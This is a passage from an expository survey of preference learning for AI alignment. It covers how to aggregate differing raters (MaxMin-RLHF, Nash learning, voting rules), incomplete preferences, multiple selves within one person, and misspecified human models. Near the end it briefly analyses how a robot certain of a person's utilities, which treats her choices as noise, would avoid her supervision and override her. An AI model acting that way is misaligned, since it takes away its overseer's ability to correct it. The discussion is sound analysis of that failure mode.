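They tried this on the chatbot data mentioned earlier, which combines helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons. The version with normal distributions gave an r² of 0.89 for the helpfulness data, 0.77 for the harmlessness data and 0.53 for the two combined. The other version gave 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41. The drop for the combined data shows that the method can detect a conflict nobody recorded. But an r² of 0.53 indicates a conflict in the first version and no conflict in the second, so a designer needs a comparable dataset to judge the number against.

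The conflict in this test was between two sets of instructions, not between people with different values. Random errors also widen the spread, so a low r² might only mean that the raters were careless. Asking raters the same question twice would help distinguish carelessness from real disagreement.

The formula also draws the two rewards independently, as if different people had judged the two options. Suppose every rater prefers a corrected report to the original, but they disagree widely about how good each one is. If both rewards have a wide spread, the formula predicts a nearly even vote, so the fit has to understate either the disagreement or the unanimous preference.

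The designer still has to decide how to use the range of rewards. Siththaranjan and colleagues scored each answer by the 1st percentile of its range. With this scoring, the version with evenly spaced values preferred the harmful answer in 13.4% of the earlier test pairs of safe and harmful answers, compared with 25.1% for the standard reward model. Accuracy on helpfulness fell only from 68.2% to 66.2%. When they scored answers by the average instead, the same model preferred the harmful answer in 32.1% of pairs, so the improvement came from the cautious scoring.

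Cautious scoring gives most weight to the people who like an answer least, which suits safety but can hurt a minority. Suppose advice about the Pell Grant is worth 1 to the students who need it and −0.1 to everyone else, and leaving it out is worth 0 to everyone. The 1st percentile is −0.1 with the advice and 0 without it, so a system that scores answers this way would leave the advice out.

### Types of rater and personal models

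A range of rewards shows that people disagree but not what any one of them wants. *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (Poddar, Wan and colleagues, 2024) fits a reward function r(s, z) that depends on the answer s and on a short list of numbers z describing the user. One neural network, the encoder, takes several of a person's comparisons and estimates a distribution over z. Another uses z to predict that person's other choices. Training favours accurate predictions and penalises estimates of z far from a standard starting distribution, which keeps the encoder from inferring too much from a few comparisons.

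The designer needs to know which comparisons came from the same person, but nothing else about her. Poddar and colleagues report that their system predicted preferences on language tasks 10% to 25% better than existing methods. They also found that it could adapt to a new user with far fewer questions if it chose them to reduce its uncertainty about z.

The number of comparisons a system needs from a new user depends on how much it has already learned from others. Suppose some users prefer detailed answers and pick them 80% of the time, while the rest prefer concise ones and pick those 80% of the time. If the two types are equally common, guessing a new user's type from one comparison is right 80% of the time, and guessing from the majority of five is right 94% of the time. Learning one person's preference without data from others takes far more comparisons.

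A member of a minority has to give more evidence before the system identifies her type. If only one user in ten likes detail, the odds that a new user is that type start at 1 to 9, and each detailed choice she makes multiplies them by 4. After one such choice, the system still gives a 69% probability that she prefers concise answers. She has to make at least two more detailed choices than concise ones before the minority type becomes more likely. A user whose tastes match no type in the training data may never get a good model, however many questions she answers.

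*RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation* (2024) also warns that one person may provide too little data for an accurate model, and studies both personal models and ways to combine them. In their survey *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) say that fitting a separate model for each user is infeasible with so little data. The methods they describe instead express each person's reward function as a mixture of shared components, so that only the weights differ between people.

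Learning which types of people exist takes less data per person than learning which type a particular person is. Asking the same question twice separates careless raters from groups that firmly disagree, and asking each person to compare a second pair of answers similarly shows which preferences go together. Halpern and colleagues describe proofs that, under mild conditions, two comparisons per person are enough to recover the full distribution of types, but one is not. They also cite work suggesting that asking for the best of three answers, or recording how long a rater takes to choose, could provide similar information.

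Some of the same researchers proposed a method in 2025 that doesn't group raters. It fits a small set of reward functions whose combined votes match the observed share of raters who preferred each answer in every pair. The system can then show one answer from each function, or pick one at random. But more than one set can match the same shares. An even split between the rankings A, B, C and C, B, A gives 50% on every pair, and so does an even split between A, C, B and B, C, A, even though nobody puts B first in the first split and half the raters do in the second.

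### Serving the worst-off group

Even when the groups are known, we still have to decide how one system should serve all of them. *MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) follows the egalitarian principle in social choice theory and chooses the policy that gives the worst-off group as much reward as possible.

The algorithm first sorts raters into a fixed number of groups. It assigns each rater to the reward function that best predicts their answers, refits each reward function to its assigned raters, and repeats both steps until the assignments stop changing. It then trains the policy in rounds, each time calculating every group's expected reward under the current policy and updating the policy to benefit the group with the lowest. A penalty still discourages the policy from moving too far from the original model.

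Chakraborty and colleagues used GPT-4 to simulate two groups of raters with opposing preferences. The table shows how often a single reward model, trained on both groups' answers, predicted each group's choices.

| Majority to minority | Accuracy for majority | Accuracy for minority |
|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 66.8% | 70.4% |
| 2:1 | 72.8% | 48.8% |
| 6:1 | 72.4% | 45.2% |
| 10:1 | 71.6% | 42.0% |

Guessing would score 50%, so at ten to one the model got the minority's preferences backwards more often than not.

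The MaxMin policy beat the original language model 57.5% of the time by one group's standards and 60.0% by the other's. A policy trained on a single reward from a ten-to-one mixture scored 55.1% and 45.1%. But the MaxMin groups came from 60 simulated users divided evenly, so the fairer comparison is with a single reward trained on an even mixture, which scored 56.0% and 52.0%. On two other pairs of preferences, the gains over an even mixture were between about one and three points, which could be chance with only 50 test prompts.

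Sorting the raters was also easier than it would be with people, because the designers knew there were two groups and the simulated raters within each group followed the same instructions. The algorithm had placed every rater in the correct group by its fourth round.

Under MaxMin, a small group can also determine the result. Suppose 95 readers value report B at 1 and report A at 0.5, while five readers value B at 0.2 and A at 0.3. The five are worst off with either report, so MaxMin selects A. Compared with B, each of the five gains 0.1 and each of the other 95 loses 0.5.

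Even which group is worst off is uncertain, because adding a constant to all of a group's rewards changes none of its comparisons. If we add 1 to the five readers' rewards, they value the reports at 1.2 and 1.3. The 95 are then worst off with either report, and MaxMin selects B. The designer therefore has to put the groups' rewards on a common scale with a common zero, and the groups' comparisons can't show whether that scale and zero are correct.

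### A policy that no other beats

Nash learning avoids comparing the strength of people's preferences by counting votes. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, train a model that takes two answers and predicts the share of people who prefer one to the other. They then look for the policy whose answers do best against the strongest possible rival:

π* = the policy π with the highest value of [min over π′ of P(π beats π′)]

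P(π beats π′) is the chance that a random person prefers an answer drawn from π to one drawn from π′. This defines a game in which two players each choose a policy. When both choose π*, neither can gain by switching, so the pair is a Nash equilibrium. No other policy's answers are preferred to those of π* more than half the time. The algorithm trains the current policy against a blend of itself and the original model.

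The method needs no information about individual raters, and it can represent majority preferences that form a cycle, which a reward function cannot. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* gives an example with 23 voters, whom we can treat as readers ranking three reports. Four rank them A > B > C, four A > C > B, nine B > C > A, four C > A > B, and two C > B > A.

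| Contest | Votes | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | 12 to 11 | 1 |
| B against C | 13 to 10 | 3 |
| C against A | 15 to 8 | 7 |

Each report loses to one of the others. Let a, b and c be the probabilities with which the policy writes each report. Against a rival that always writes A, the policy gains 7 votes whenever it writes C and loses 1 whenever it writes B. At the equilibrium these cancel, and the same holds against the other two reports:

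- against A: 7c − b = 0
- against B: a − 3c = 0
- against C: 3b − 7a = 0

So b = 7c and a = 3c, and since the three must add up to 1, the policy writes A with probability 3/11, B with 7/11 and C with 1/11. Each report's probability is proportional to the margin in the contest between the other two.

The standard fit to pooled feedback follows Borda count, which would choose C, the report that the Nash policy produces least often. Only four of the 23 readers (17%) rank C last. Under the Nash policy, a random reader has a 37% chance of getting the report she likes least, and the same chance of getting her favourite. A policy that no rival can beat in a vote may therefore be a poor compromise.

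Munos and colleagues argue that mixing answers reflects diverse preferences better than always giving one. In their example, three almost equally common types of people have preferences that form a cycle. A slight change in the share of each type makes a reward-based system switch from always giving one answer to always giving another, while the probabilities in the Nash solution change smoothly.

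This smoothness lasts only while there is a cycle. If one of the 23 readers changes her ranking from A, B, C to B, A, C, then B beats A by 12 to 11 and wins both its contests, so the Nash policy writes B every time, up from 64%. The policy also doesn't mix reports when people disagree without forming a cycle. If 70% of readers prefer B and 30% prefer A, it always writes B. In the earlier example of 51 readers who rank the reports A, B, C and 49 who rank them B, C, A, it always writes A, which 49 people like least.

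The best argument for Nash learning is the worst-case guarantee on average utility that Gölz and colleagues proved. But the equilibrium can be hard to reach. *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) proves that a simple form of self-play converges, but finds a possible stability problem and proposes a modified algorithm to address it. Munos and colleagues tested their version on text summarisation with a language model as the judge, so their experiment doesn't show whether it serves groups of people better.

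### Choosing the voting rule on purpose

*Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* argues that developers should make the choice of voting rule explicit. In one of its proposals, several raters rank the same answers, a voting rule merges their rankings, and the reward model learns from the merged ranking. In another, a model predicts how a person with given characteristics would rate each answer. The developer uses it to simulate a sample of people who match the affected population and combines the predicted ratings. The simulated people could also vote each time a user asks something. That would let a developer change the voting rule without retraining the system, but the accuracy of the votes would depend on how well the model predicts people's tastes from their characteristics.

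According to the proposal, such a process should be fairer, give more accurate feedback on questions of fact and win wider acceptance. The stronger argument for it is that there is no neutral default. Halpern and colleagues point out that many developers reduce the answers on each pair to a majority vote before they fit the reward, treating the minority's answers as noise. This amounts to the Copeland rule, which ranks options by how many majority contests they win. In the example with 51 and 49 readers, this rule picks report A, while fitting the reward to the original answers picks report B.

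Social choice theory also identifies faults that matter particularly for language models. A model can produce many versions of the same answer, and Borda count is sensitive to near-copies. In the same example, if report C were a slightly worse copy of B, adding it would turn A's win into a win for B. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction that reduces an answer's weight as the number of similar answers grows. The designer has to specify how to measure similarity. The proof also assumes that people are almost evenly split between near-copies, so it doesn't cover a copy that everyone can see is worse.

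However, the theory doesn't determine which rule to use. With the 23 readers, C wins under Borda count. A wins under instant runoff, which eliminates the option with the fewest first places and recounts. B wins under ranked pairs, which breaks the cycle by ignoring the narrowest majority. All three rules are well established, and someone still has to decide which one suits the purpose and defend that decision to the people it affects.

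### Who the raters are

A voting rule can combine only the preferences that the developer collects. The Stanford course slides *Whose Preferences?* give the example of an assistant that learns from past reviews to help 5,000 conference reviewers. If every review counts equally, people who write more reviews have more influence. The slides suggest that these people are often senior researchers and native English speakers. The assistant then suits them better, so they use it more and provide more data. In the slides' illustrative model, a 10% advantage grows to 40% after 15 rounds.

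The developer can give every person equal weight, or collect a minimum number of answers from each group. Both make the estimates noisier for the same number of answers, and both require the developer to decide which groups matter and to know who belongs to them. Kirk's *Putting the H Back in RLHF* presents PRISM, the collection of chatbot ratings mentioned earlier, as a resource for this purpose because it links each rating to detailed information about the rater.

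*Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* suggests selecting a representative group with the methods used for citizens' assemblies, or letting the people affected elect representatives. The affected population is fairly clear for a public service, but not for a chatbot used in many countries. Deciding whom to include could affect the chatbot's answers more than choosing between Borda count and Nash learning.

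### Raters who misreport

Raters who know that their ratings will shape a system may exaggerate. Suppose three raters score an answer out of 10, and their honest scores are 3, 6 and 6. The average is 5. If the first rater reports 0, the average falls to 4, which is closer to what she thinks the answer deserves. The median stays at 6 whatever score she gives, so she gains nothing by exaggerating. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* notes that raters can't gain by exaggerating under the median as long as each one only wants the final score to be close to her honest score.

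Every reasonable voting rule for choosing between three or more options sometimes gives people a reason to misreport their preferences. MaxMin updates the policy for whichever group seems worst off, so a group can gain influence by overstating how much it dislikes the current answers.

Some researchers propose payments to keep raters honest. According to *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), these schemes often extend a method from auction theory in which each participant pays for the loss her report causes the others. *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation* also attaches a cost to feedback so that honest reporting is in each person's interest. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* instead assumes that raters care about what the final policy does, not about the estimated reward. This seems more realistic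 for people who rate a system they will use, although a contractor who will never use it may have little reason to manipulate it.

Personal models remove most of the incentive to lie. If a user's answers mainly affect her own service, lying about what she likes will only make that service worse.

### Personal models and personal biases

The same separation also preserves each person's mistakes. Suppose two people both value report A more than report B by 0.65, with β = 1. B's length adds 1.5 to the log-odds that the first person picks it and subtracts 1.5 for the second, who dislikes long documents. The first picks B 70% of the time and the second 10%. If the designer pools their answers, A wins about 60% of the votes, and A is the report both people value more. A personal model produces B for the first person, and more data only reinforces the error. Pooling helps here only because the two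 biases are opposite.

Halpern and colleagues report a related concern that personalisation may narrow what people read and reinforce their existing views. Some researchers have therefore called for limits on it. A designer could, for example, personalise length and tone but use pooled judgements of accuracy. She would then have to decide which features are matters of taste, and a preference for confident prose could be either a taste or a bias.

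Separate systems also can't settle questions that need a single answer. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* gives the example of a national government that wants one system for all its citizens. It adds that several systems with different goals might conflict with one another.

### Matching the method to the situation

| Situation | Suitable method | What the designer needs | Main weakness |
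|---|---|---|---|
| Raters judge a matter of fact and make independent errors | Pooled feedback | Comparisons from many raters | Errors that raters share |
| The answers are anonymous and the designer wants to find contested ones | Distributional preference learning | Comparisons, and a similar dataset to judge r² against | It can't distinguish disagreement from carelessness |
| The system can answer each person differently | Mixture of types or personal models | Several answers from each person, linked to her | It learns each person's biases along with her tastes |
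| One system serves a few distinct groups, and failing any of them would be serious | MaxMin-RLHF | The number of groups and a common scale for their rewards | A small group can decide the result |
| One system serves everyone, majorities run in a cycle, and varied answers are acceptable | Nash learning | A good model of how people vote on each pair | It ignores the minority when one answer wins every vote |
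| One decision binds everyone, and people can agree on a procedure | An explicit voting rule | Representative raters and a reason for choosing the rule | Reasonable rules can pick different winners |

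## One person or one organisation as several decision-makers

Methods for combining raters require knowing that several people answered. But a single series of choices can reflect several interests without any sign of this in the record. For example, a couple does one weekly shop, a company places one order, and an overseer who wants reports to be both accurate and thorough can pick only one report at a time.

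### Refusing to swap in either direction

Suppose the overseer has report A and declines to swap it for report B. On another day she has B and declines to swap it for A. If a single utility function (a number for each option, higher for the options she prefers) governs her choices, A and B must be worth the same to her. Now someone corrects a mistake in A. She happily swaps A for the corrected version, A+, so A+ is worth more than A and therefore more than B. But when she has B, she also declines to swap it for A+, so no single utility function for the reports fits all four decisions.

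Two inner parties do fit them, if she swaps only when neither party loses and at least one gains.

| Party | A | A+ | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| Thoroughness | 1 | 1 | 3 |

The thoroughness party blocks swaps from B to A or A+, the accuracy party blocks the swap from A to B, and neither objects to replacing A with A+. Economists call preferences like hers incomplete because, for some pairs of options, she neither prefers one nor finds them equally good.

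In *Why Subagents?*, Wentworth (2019) argues that a committee whose members must all agree can represent any cycle-free preferences over a finite list of options. Each member ranks the options, and the committee moves only to an option that no member ranks lower. Representing the reports takes two members. Two members with exactly opposite rankings are also enough to represent someone who never swaps anything.

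When preferences are incomplete, counting choices can fail to reveal which option someone prefers. If the overseer started with report B in seven of the ten trials and report A in the other three, and never swapped, the seven-to-three split reflects only which report she started with. A designer can check for this by varying the starting report.

A single utility function with a switching cost can produce the same refusals. Suppose the effort of any swap lowers her utility by 1, and she values A at 0, B at 0.8 and A+ at 1.5. She swaps A for A+ because she gains 1.5, and declines the other three swaps because each would gain her less than 1. The designer can distinguish the two explanations by correcting A a second time. If each correction is worth enough for her to swap, the two together are worth at least 2. She declined to swap A for B, so B is worth less than 1 more than A. The twice-corrected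 report is therefore worth over 1 more than B, and someone with a switching cost would give up B for it. The thoroughness party would still object, since corrections add no detail.

### A set of utilities instead of one

The standard theorem of expected utility covers people who can compare any two lotteries, meaning options with known probabilities. If their preferences also meet a few other conditions, they act as if they maximised the expected value of one utility function. Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2004), in *Expected utility theory without the completeness axiom*, drop the assumption that people can compare everything. They prove that the person then acts as if she had a set U of utility functions:

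she finds p at least as good as q if and only if E_p[u] ≥ E_q[u] for every u in U

Here E_p[u] is the expected value of u under lottery p. The remaining conditions are that her preferences are transitive, that mixing each of two lotteries with the same third one doesn't change which she prefers, and that a preference that holds throughout a sequence of lotteries also holds at its limit. The theorem covers any finite list of prizes and many infinite ones.

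Lotteries are a sharper test for inner parties. Suppose report A is worth 1 to the accuracy party and 0 to the thoroughness party, report B is worth 0 to the accuracy party and 1 to the thoroughness party, and a mediocre report C is worth 0.4 to both. The overseer won't swap C for A or for B, because one party would lose each time. But she will swap C for a coin toss between A and B, which is worth 0.5 to both. A person with one utility function could never make these choices, because she would value the toss at the average of A and B, which can't be more than C if neither A nor B is.

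Dubra and colleagues also show that behaviour doesn't fully determine the set of utilities. A third party whose utilities average those of the first two would never change a decision, because it loses only when one of them does, so choices can't reveal how many parties there are. Multiplying one party's utilities by ten wouldn't change any decision either, so a machine that has to write one report can't learn from the set how much accuracy to trade for thoroughness.

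Wentworth later reconsidered whether such a committee would last. *Why Not Subagents?* (2023) describes two friends who share a pizza and can each veto a change of topping. John values mushroom at 2, anchovy at 1 and pepperoni at 3, while David values them at 1, 3 and 2. Suppose they have mushroom half the time and someone offers to swap it for anchovy, and the other half they have anchovy and someone offers pepperoni. John vetoes the first swap and David the second, so John averages 1.5 and David 2. If they agree in advance to drop both vetoes, John averages 2 and David 2.5.

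The post argues that parties with such vetoes always gain from a bargain of this kind, rolling dice if necessary to balance the concessions, and that they keep bargaining until one utility function describes the group. The argument is informal, and it assumes that the parties hold the same beliefs about future offers and keep their promises. Company directors can sign a contract, but it is less clear what would hold the parts of one mind to an agreement. If the parties do strike a bargain, a machine that learned their old vetoes will have an outdated model of their preferences.

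### Planners, doers and successive selves

Evans and colleagues explained temptation by hyperbolic discounting in a single person, but other accounts explain it by a conflict between several selves. Thaler and Shefrin (1981) model a person as an organisation in *An Economic Theory of Self-Control*. In the working paper of the same name, Shefrin and Thaler (1978) give each period its own doer, who controls spending in that period and cares only about enjoyment in that period. A single planner cares about every period. Lifetime spending can't exceed lifetime income, so money one doer spends is unavailable to the others. The planner's problem is much like that of an employer whose staff have their own aims.

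The evidence for treating one person as several decision-makers is that people give up money to restrict their own choices. For many years Americans put savings into Christmas clubs, which paid no interest, although ordinary accounts did. A person with consistent tastes gains nothing from having fewer options. But a single decision-maker who discounts hyperbolically, and knows it, would also lock her savings away, so Christmas clubs are consistent with both explanations.

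A better test would use a temptation she will resist. If resisting takes effort, the planner would pay to have the doughnuts removed even on days when she wouldn't have eaten them, whereas a hyperbolic discounter who knows she won't eat them would pay nothing.

Shefrin and Thaler also point out that knowing a person's tastes will change isn't enough to decide which taste to serve. A man shops at three o'clock, when he wants fish for dinner, but knows that by dinner time he will want meat. It makes sense for him to buy fish only if he regards his earlier preference as the right one. The planner-doer model builds in that judgement by giving the planner the long-term view. For a machine that learns from the man, the judgement is a normative assumption that his purchases can't confirm.

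In *A Selectionist View of the Ego*, the psychiatrist George Ainslie explains the will without assuming a planner. He argues that it results from bargaining between present and future selves. As in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, each self gains if all of them resist temptation, but each would rather be the one that gives in. The present self resists because today's choice indicates what later selves will do.

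Suppose that each day she can have 4 at once or 7 a day later, and she divides every reward by 1 plus the delay in days. If she considers only today's choice, she compares 4 with 7/2 = 3.5 and gives in. If she believes that she will choose the same way on the next two days as she does today, she compares 4 + 4/2 + 4/3 = 7.33 with 7/2 + 7/3 + 7/4 = 7.58, and she waits. Someone who discounts by a constant factor would decide the same way in both cases.

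The view of a person as several bargaining selves predicts that a single lapse will change her later choices even though her tastes and options stay the same. Bénabou and Tirole (2004) model this effect formally in *Willpower and Personal Rules*. In their model, people remember their past motives imperfectly and judge their willpower by what they did, so a lapse becomes a precedent that weakens later restraint. A fixed discounting formula does not capture this effect. But a single person who treats her own behaviour as evidence about herself would also show it, without any bargaining between selves.

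Ainslie adds that linking choices together has compulsive side effects. A woman with a rule against eating cake may refuse a slice at her daughter's wedding for fear of breaking it. A machine that watched her would infer that she dislikes cake or cares little about the wedding.

### Parts with different concerns

Kulveit (2018), in *Multi-agent predictive minds and AI alignment*, divides the mind into subsystems with different concerns, rather than into selves at different times. One subsystem tracks hunger and another tracks social status, and each prompts action when its variable departs from the desired level. The person's behaviour results from the interaction of these subsystems and may not fit any utility function. Kulveit calls this model a best guess and admits to having no formal training in cognitive neuroscience.

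The model predicts that people will be more consistent when one subsystem is in charge. Someone may trade shares for money at steady rates, but trade money, free time and friendship against one another at very different rates in different situations. Inner conflict may also lead to inaction. An overseer who gives no feedback on a report may have no opinion, or she may have two that cancel out. A machine that records only the outcome can't distinguish the two cases.

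Kulveit's account also predicts that the wording of a question may favour one subsystem over the others, so a machine that chooses its questions also influences which part of the person answers. Ordinary framing effects in a single biased agent would look similar, but if Kulveit is right, the same few sets of priorities should recur whenever questions prompt the same part, even if those questions share no wording. The post reports no test of this.

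One commenter on the post was more optimistic and thought that if each part of the mind had its own utility function, the designer would only have to find a fair division between them, which would not be too hard. This is difficult because the parts' utilities, like those of different raters, have no common scale.

### Organisations whose members disagree about facts

Members of an organisation often disagree about what will happen as well as about what they want. Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, asks how a machine should act for two owners who know that their beliefs differ. The owners want a Pareto-optimal policy, meaning that no other policy would be better for one of them without being worse for the other, when each judges by her own beliefs.

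Critch proves that such a policy must, at every step, choose the action with the highest value of

w₁ × P₁(observations) × E₁[U₁] + w₂ × P₂(observations) × E₂[U₂]

for some starting weights w₁ and w₂. P₁(observations) is the probability that the first owner's beliefs gave to everything the machine has observed so far, given its own actions. E₁[U₁] is her expected utility under those beliefs, given the observations. The machine therefore gives more and more weight to the *wishes* of whichever owner makes better *predictions*.

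In Critch's example, Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake. A whole cake is worth 30 to either of them, half is worth 20 and none is worth 0. Alice is 90% sure that the cake will look red to the robot's sensors, and Bob is 90% sure that it will look green. They can agree that Alice gets the whole cake if it looks red and Bob gets it if it looks green. Each then expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, which is more than the 20 from an even split.

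Suppose the starting weights are equal and the cake looks red. The weights are now 0.9 to 0.1, so giving Alice the whole cake scores 27 and splitting it scores 20. A machine that kept the weights equal would always split the cake. Critch proves that no fixed weights can reproduce the agreement, and that every policy with fixed weights has a worse expected outcome than the agreement for at least one owner. When the owners have the same beliefs, the weights don't change.

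If one director assigns twice as much probability as the other to each quarter's actual results, her weight relative to his grows about a thousandfold in ten quarters. A machine that fitted one reward function to the company's decisions would infer that the company's values had changed, or would average early compromises with later one-sided choices.

A single agent with unusual beliefs could behave exactly like two owners who have struck a bargain, so no one could distinguish them by their decisions alone. Critch's proof constructs such an agent. It believes that either Alice is right about the world and her wishes should be served, or Bob is right and his should. To this agent, each observation that favours Alice's beliefs is therefore also evidence for her values.

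It is also debatable whether the owners should want the bargain. Whatever the cake's colour, one of them gets 30 and the other gets nothing, whereas an even split would give them 40 in total. An outsider who thinks both colours equally likely would expect the deal to give each owner 15. Both owners find it attractive only because at least one of them is badly wrong about the colour.

Critch acknowledges several other gaps. A policy that ignores one owner entirely is also Pareto-optimal, and the theorem doesn't choose the starting weights. Owners may misreport their beliefs or wishes. The result also assumes they know each other's beliefs and still disagree, which is unrealistic if one has seen evidence the other hasn't.

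### Testing whether a household acts as one

Critch describes what an efficient group would do. Economists have tested whether real households behave like one person, like an efficient group or like neither. Browning and Chiappori (1998), in *Efficient Intra-Household Allocations*, assume only that a couple wastes no opportunity to make one partner better off at no cost to the other. The couple then acts as if it maximised

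μ × U₁ + (1 − μ) × U₂

where μ is the first partner's weight. It can change with prices, with income and with anything else that affects who has more say.

One way to test whether the couple acts as one person is to check whether their spending depends on who earns the money. If they share a single utility function, only their total income should matter. Suppose, with invented numbers, that £100 of monthly earnings moves from him to her, and the couple then spends £12 more on books, £4 more on food and £16 less on tools. That would be evidence against a single utility function, unless she earns the money in a new job that itself created a need for books.

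It is still compatible with an efficient couple, and a second influence on μ can test whether the couple is efficient. Suppose a change in divorce law also strengthens her position. Because the new law acts only through μ, it must change spending in the same proportions, for example by +6, +2 and −8. If the changes were +6, −8 and +2 instead, a shift in one weight could not explain both results.

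The other test uses prices. Suppose someone compensates a single person for each price rise, so that she can still afford what she bought before. A £1 rise in the price of books then changes her purchases of food by as much as a £1 rise in the price of food changes her purchases of books. If we put these effects for every pair of goods in a table S, the table is symmetric. For a couple, a price rise can also change who has more say, so

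S = (a symmetric table) + u × vᵀ

where uᵢ is how much purchases of good i change with μ, and vⱼ is how much a compensated rise in the price of good j changes μ. The table can therefore depart from symmetry, but only in a pattern that one list of numbers for the rows and one for the columns can produce.

Browning and Chiappori applied these tests to Canadian surveys of household spending. They rejected symmetry for couples but not for people living alone. They also rejected the hypothesis that couples pool their income, but did not reject any of the conditions for an efficient couple, though this doesn't prove that those conditions hold. The results for people living alone are still a useful check on theories of the divided self, because these people's ordinary spending showed no clear sign of more than one decision-maker.

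### How many parties, and which one to serve

Adding decision-makers to a model lets it fit more data, which makes it harder to refute. In the price test, each additional household member adds another u × vᵀ term. The test can reject a two-member model only if the survey covers at least five goods, and a three-member model only if it covers at least seven. A model with enough members will pass with any table of price effects.

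Committees with vetoes have a similar weakness. A reader of *Why Subagents?* worried that the theory might prove too much, and Wentworth replied that ruling out cycles is a serious constraint. But the post also allows choices to depend on the past. Someone may prefer New York to Boston if she came from Washington, and Boston to New York if she came from Philadelphia. Wentworth treats "New York, from Washington" and "New York, from Philadelphia" as different states. If a designer may keep splitting states this way, each state ends up containing the person's whole history. Histories never repeat, so no cycle can appear and the theory rules nothing out. It makes testable predictions only if the designer fixes the list of states in advance.

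A machine that correctly identifies the parties within a person or organisation must still decide which of them to serve. It could side with the part of a person that plans ahead and lock up the doughnuts, or it could give each part a veto. A veto favours whatever the person already has, so it isn't neutral. Kulveit warns that many proposals deal only with the conscious part of the mind, which explains and justifies what the person does. A machine that learns only from that part may learn more about what the person's society approves of than about what the person wants.

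### Forced choices and incomplete preferences

Most developers ask raters to pick one of two answers, which hides incomplete preferences. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, show how this can make a rational person look careless. Suppose she has two utilities and, when forced to choose, combines them with a weight that varies slightly from one occasion to the next. Let Δ₁ and Δ₂ be how much better option x is than option y on each utility. Then

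P(x over y) ≈ Φ([tΔ₁ + (1 − t)Δ₂] / [τ × |Δ₁ − Δ₂|])

where t is the average weight on the first utility, τ is the spread of that weight and Φ is the cumulative normal curve.

Suppose B is worse than A by 1 for accuracy and better by 1 for thoroughness. If her weight on accuracy averages 0.45 with a spread of 0.095, she picks B 70% of the time. If she instead chooses between A and a version that is better by 0.1 on both counts, the average weighted gap is still 0.1, so noisy rationality again predicts 70%. But a person with two utilities picks the better version every time, because it wins whatever the weight is. A designer could therefore look for people who are unreliable about trade-offs but reliable about small, clear improvements.

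Benavoli and colleagues connect this to assistance games, in which a robot tries to serve a person whose utilities only she knows. The robot can act at once, do nothing or let her decide. If it is certain of her utilities and thinks that she errs at random, it gains nothing by letting her decide and will avoid her supervision. Forcing her to choose between options can therefore lead the robot to override her even when she has made no mistakes. If she is rational and may answer that two options are incomparable, letting her decide is never dominated, meaning that no other action is better on every utility.

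The repair is weaker than it sounds, because "never dominated" means only that the robot may let her decide, and acting at once may be undominated too. If she really does make random errors and the robot is certain of her utilities, letting her decide is still always dominated. Benavoli and colleagues call the current procedure flawed from the start, but Christiano and colleagues already let people say that they couldn't compare two clips. Forced choices are informative when the overseer can have only one report, because her average weight shows how she tends to settle the trade-off.

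In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) criticise four common assumptions: that people approximately maximise a utility function, that rational agents should maximise expected utility, that a machine serving one person should satisfy that person's preferences, and that a machine serving many should satisfy their combined preferences. In one of their examples, someone must choose between staying in a democracy at severe risk of poverty and moving to a country with material security but no political freedom. She may have no overall ranking of the two, and scoring them on a single scale would assign her one.

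They suggest that people decide in three stages. People first evaluate the options by separate standards, such as honesty and helpfulness. Then they weigh those evaluations against one another where they can, and leave some options unranked. Finally, they act on the resulting partial ranking. A machine could represent the first stage with a separate score for each standard and learn what the standards mean partly from language models.

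One reply is that a machine often has to act anyway. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that a bare list of comparisons gives little guidance in new situations, and that utility functions are useful because they are compact. They describe utility functions as approximations at best, but an approximation may be enough for choosing between two reports. They also consider reward learning suitable for narrow tasks in which people are willing to trade off their values against each other.

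For broader tasks, they propose that a machine follow standards suited to its role, which everyone with a stake should negotiate. A standard for research assistants could require sound references even when an overseer keeps choosing confident reports without them. The machine would not then have to decide which of the decision-makers within the overseer to obey. But the people who negotiate the standard will also disagree, have biases and judge reports by their length, so whoever writes it down needs a way to combine their views and recognise their mistakes.

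## How far a wrong human model throws off the inferred values

Every human model described so far leaves something out, so a designer needs to know how far the omission throws off the inferred values. If a slightly wrong model leads to slightly wrong values, each improvement to the model is worth making. But a slight error might also lead to values nothing like the overseer's.

Two groups have studied this mathematically for systems that learn from behaviour, and their answers seem to conflict. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022), are fairly optimistic that better human models will give better inferred rewards. Skalse and Abate, in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) and later work, find that some errors, however small, remove any guarantee about the inferred rewards.

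### When a small error stays small

Hong and colleagues study reward functions described by a few unknown numbers, θ. The machine picks the θ that makes the observed actions most probable under its human model. They measure the error in the reward as the squared distance between the inferred θ and the true θ. They measure the error in the human model as the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the person's actual choice probabilities and the model's, which is zero when they match.

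They first show that a small error in the human model can make the inferred values badly wrong. In a version of their example, a person picks a number between 0 and 1 and prefers low numbers. The machine assumes she is noisily rational, which describes her almost perfectly except in a sliver just below 1, a trillionth wide, where she is a billion times more likely to choose a number than the model predicts. The model error is only about 0.01. But if the machine sees a single choice and it falls in the sliver, it infers that she likes high numbers, which is about as wrong as it can be.

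Hong and colleagues prove that such a person exists for any data, any assumed model and any task with a continuous range of actions. In their construction, every observed action is the person's most likely one, but with continuous actions this means only that the probability density is highest there. The person in the example would choose from the sliver about six times in 10,000. Hong and colleagues call the construction adversarial and think it unlikely to arise in practice.

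Their main result is a limit on the damage:

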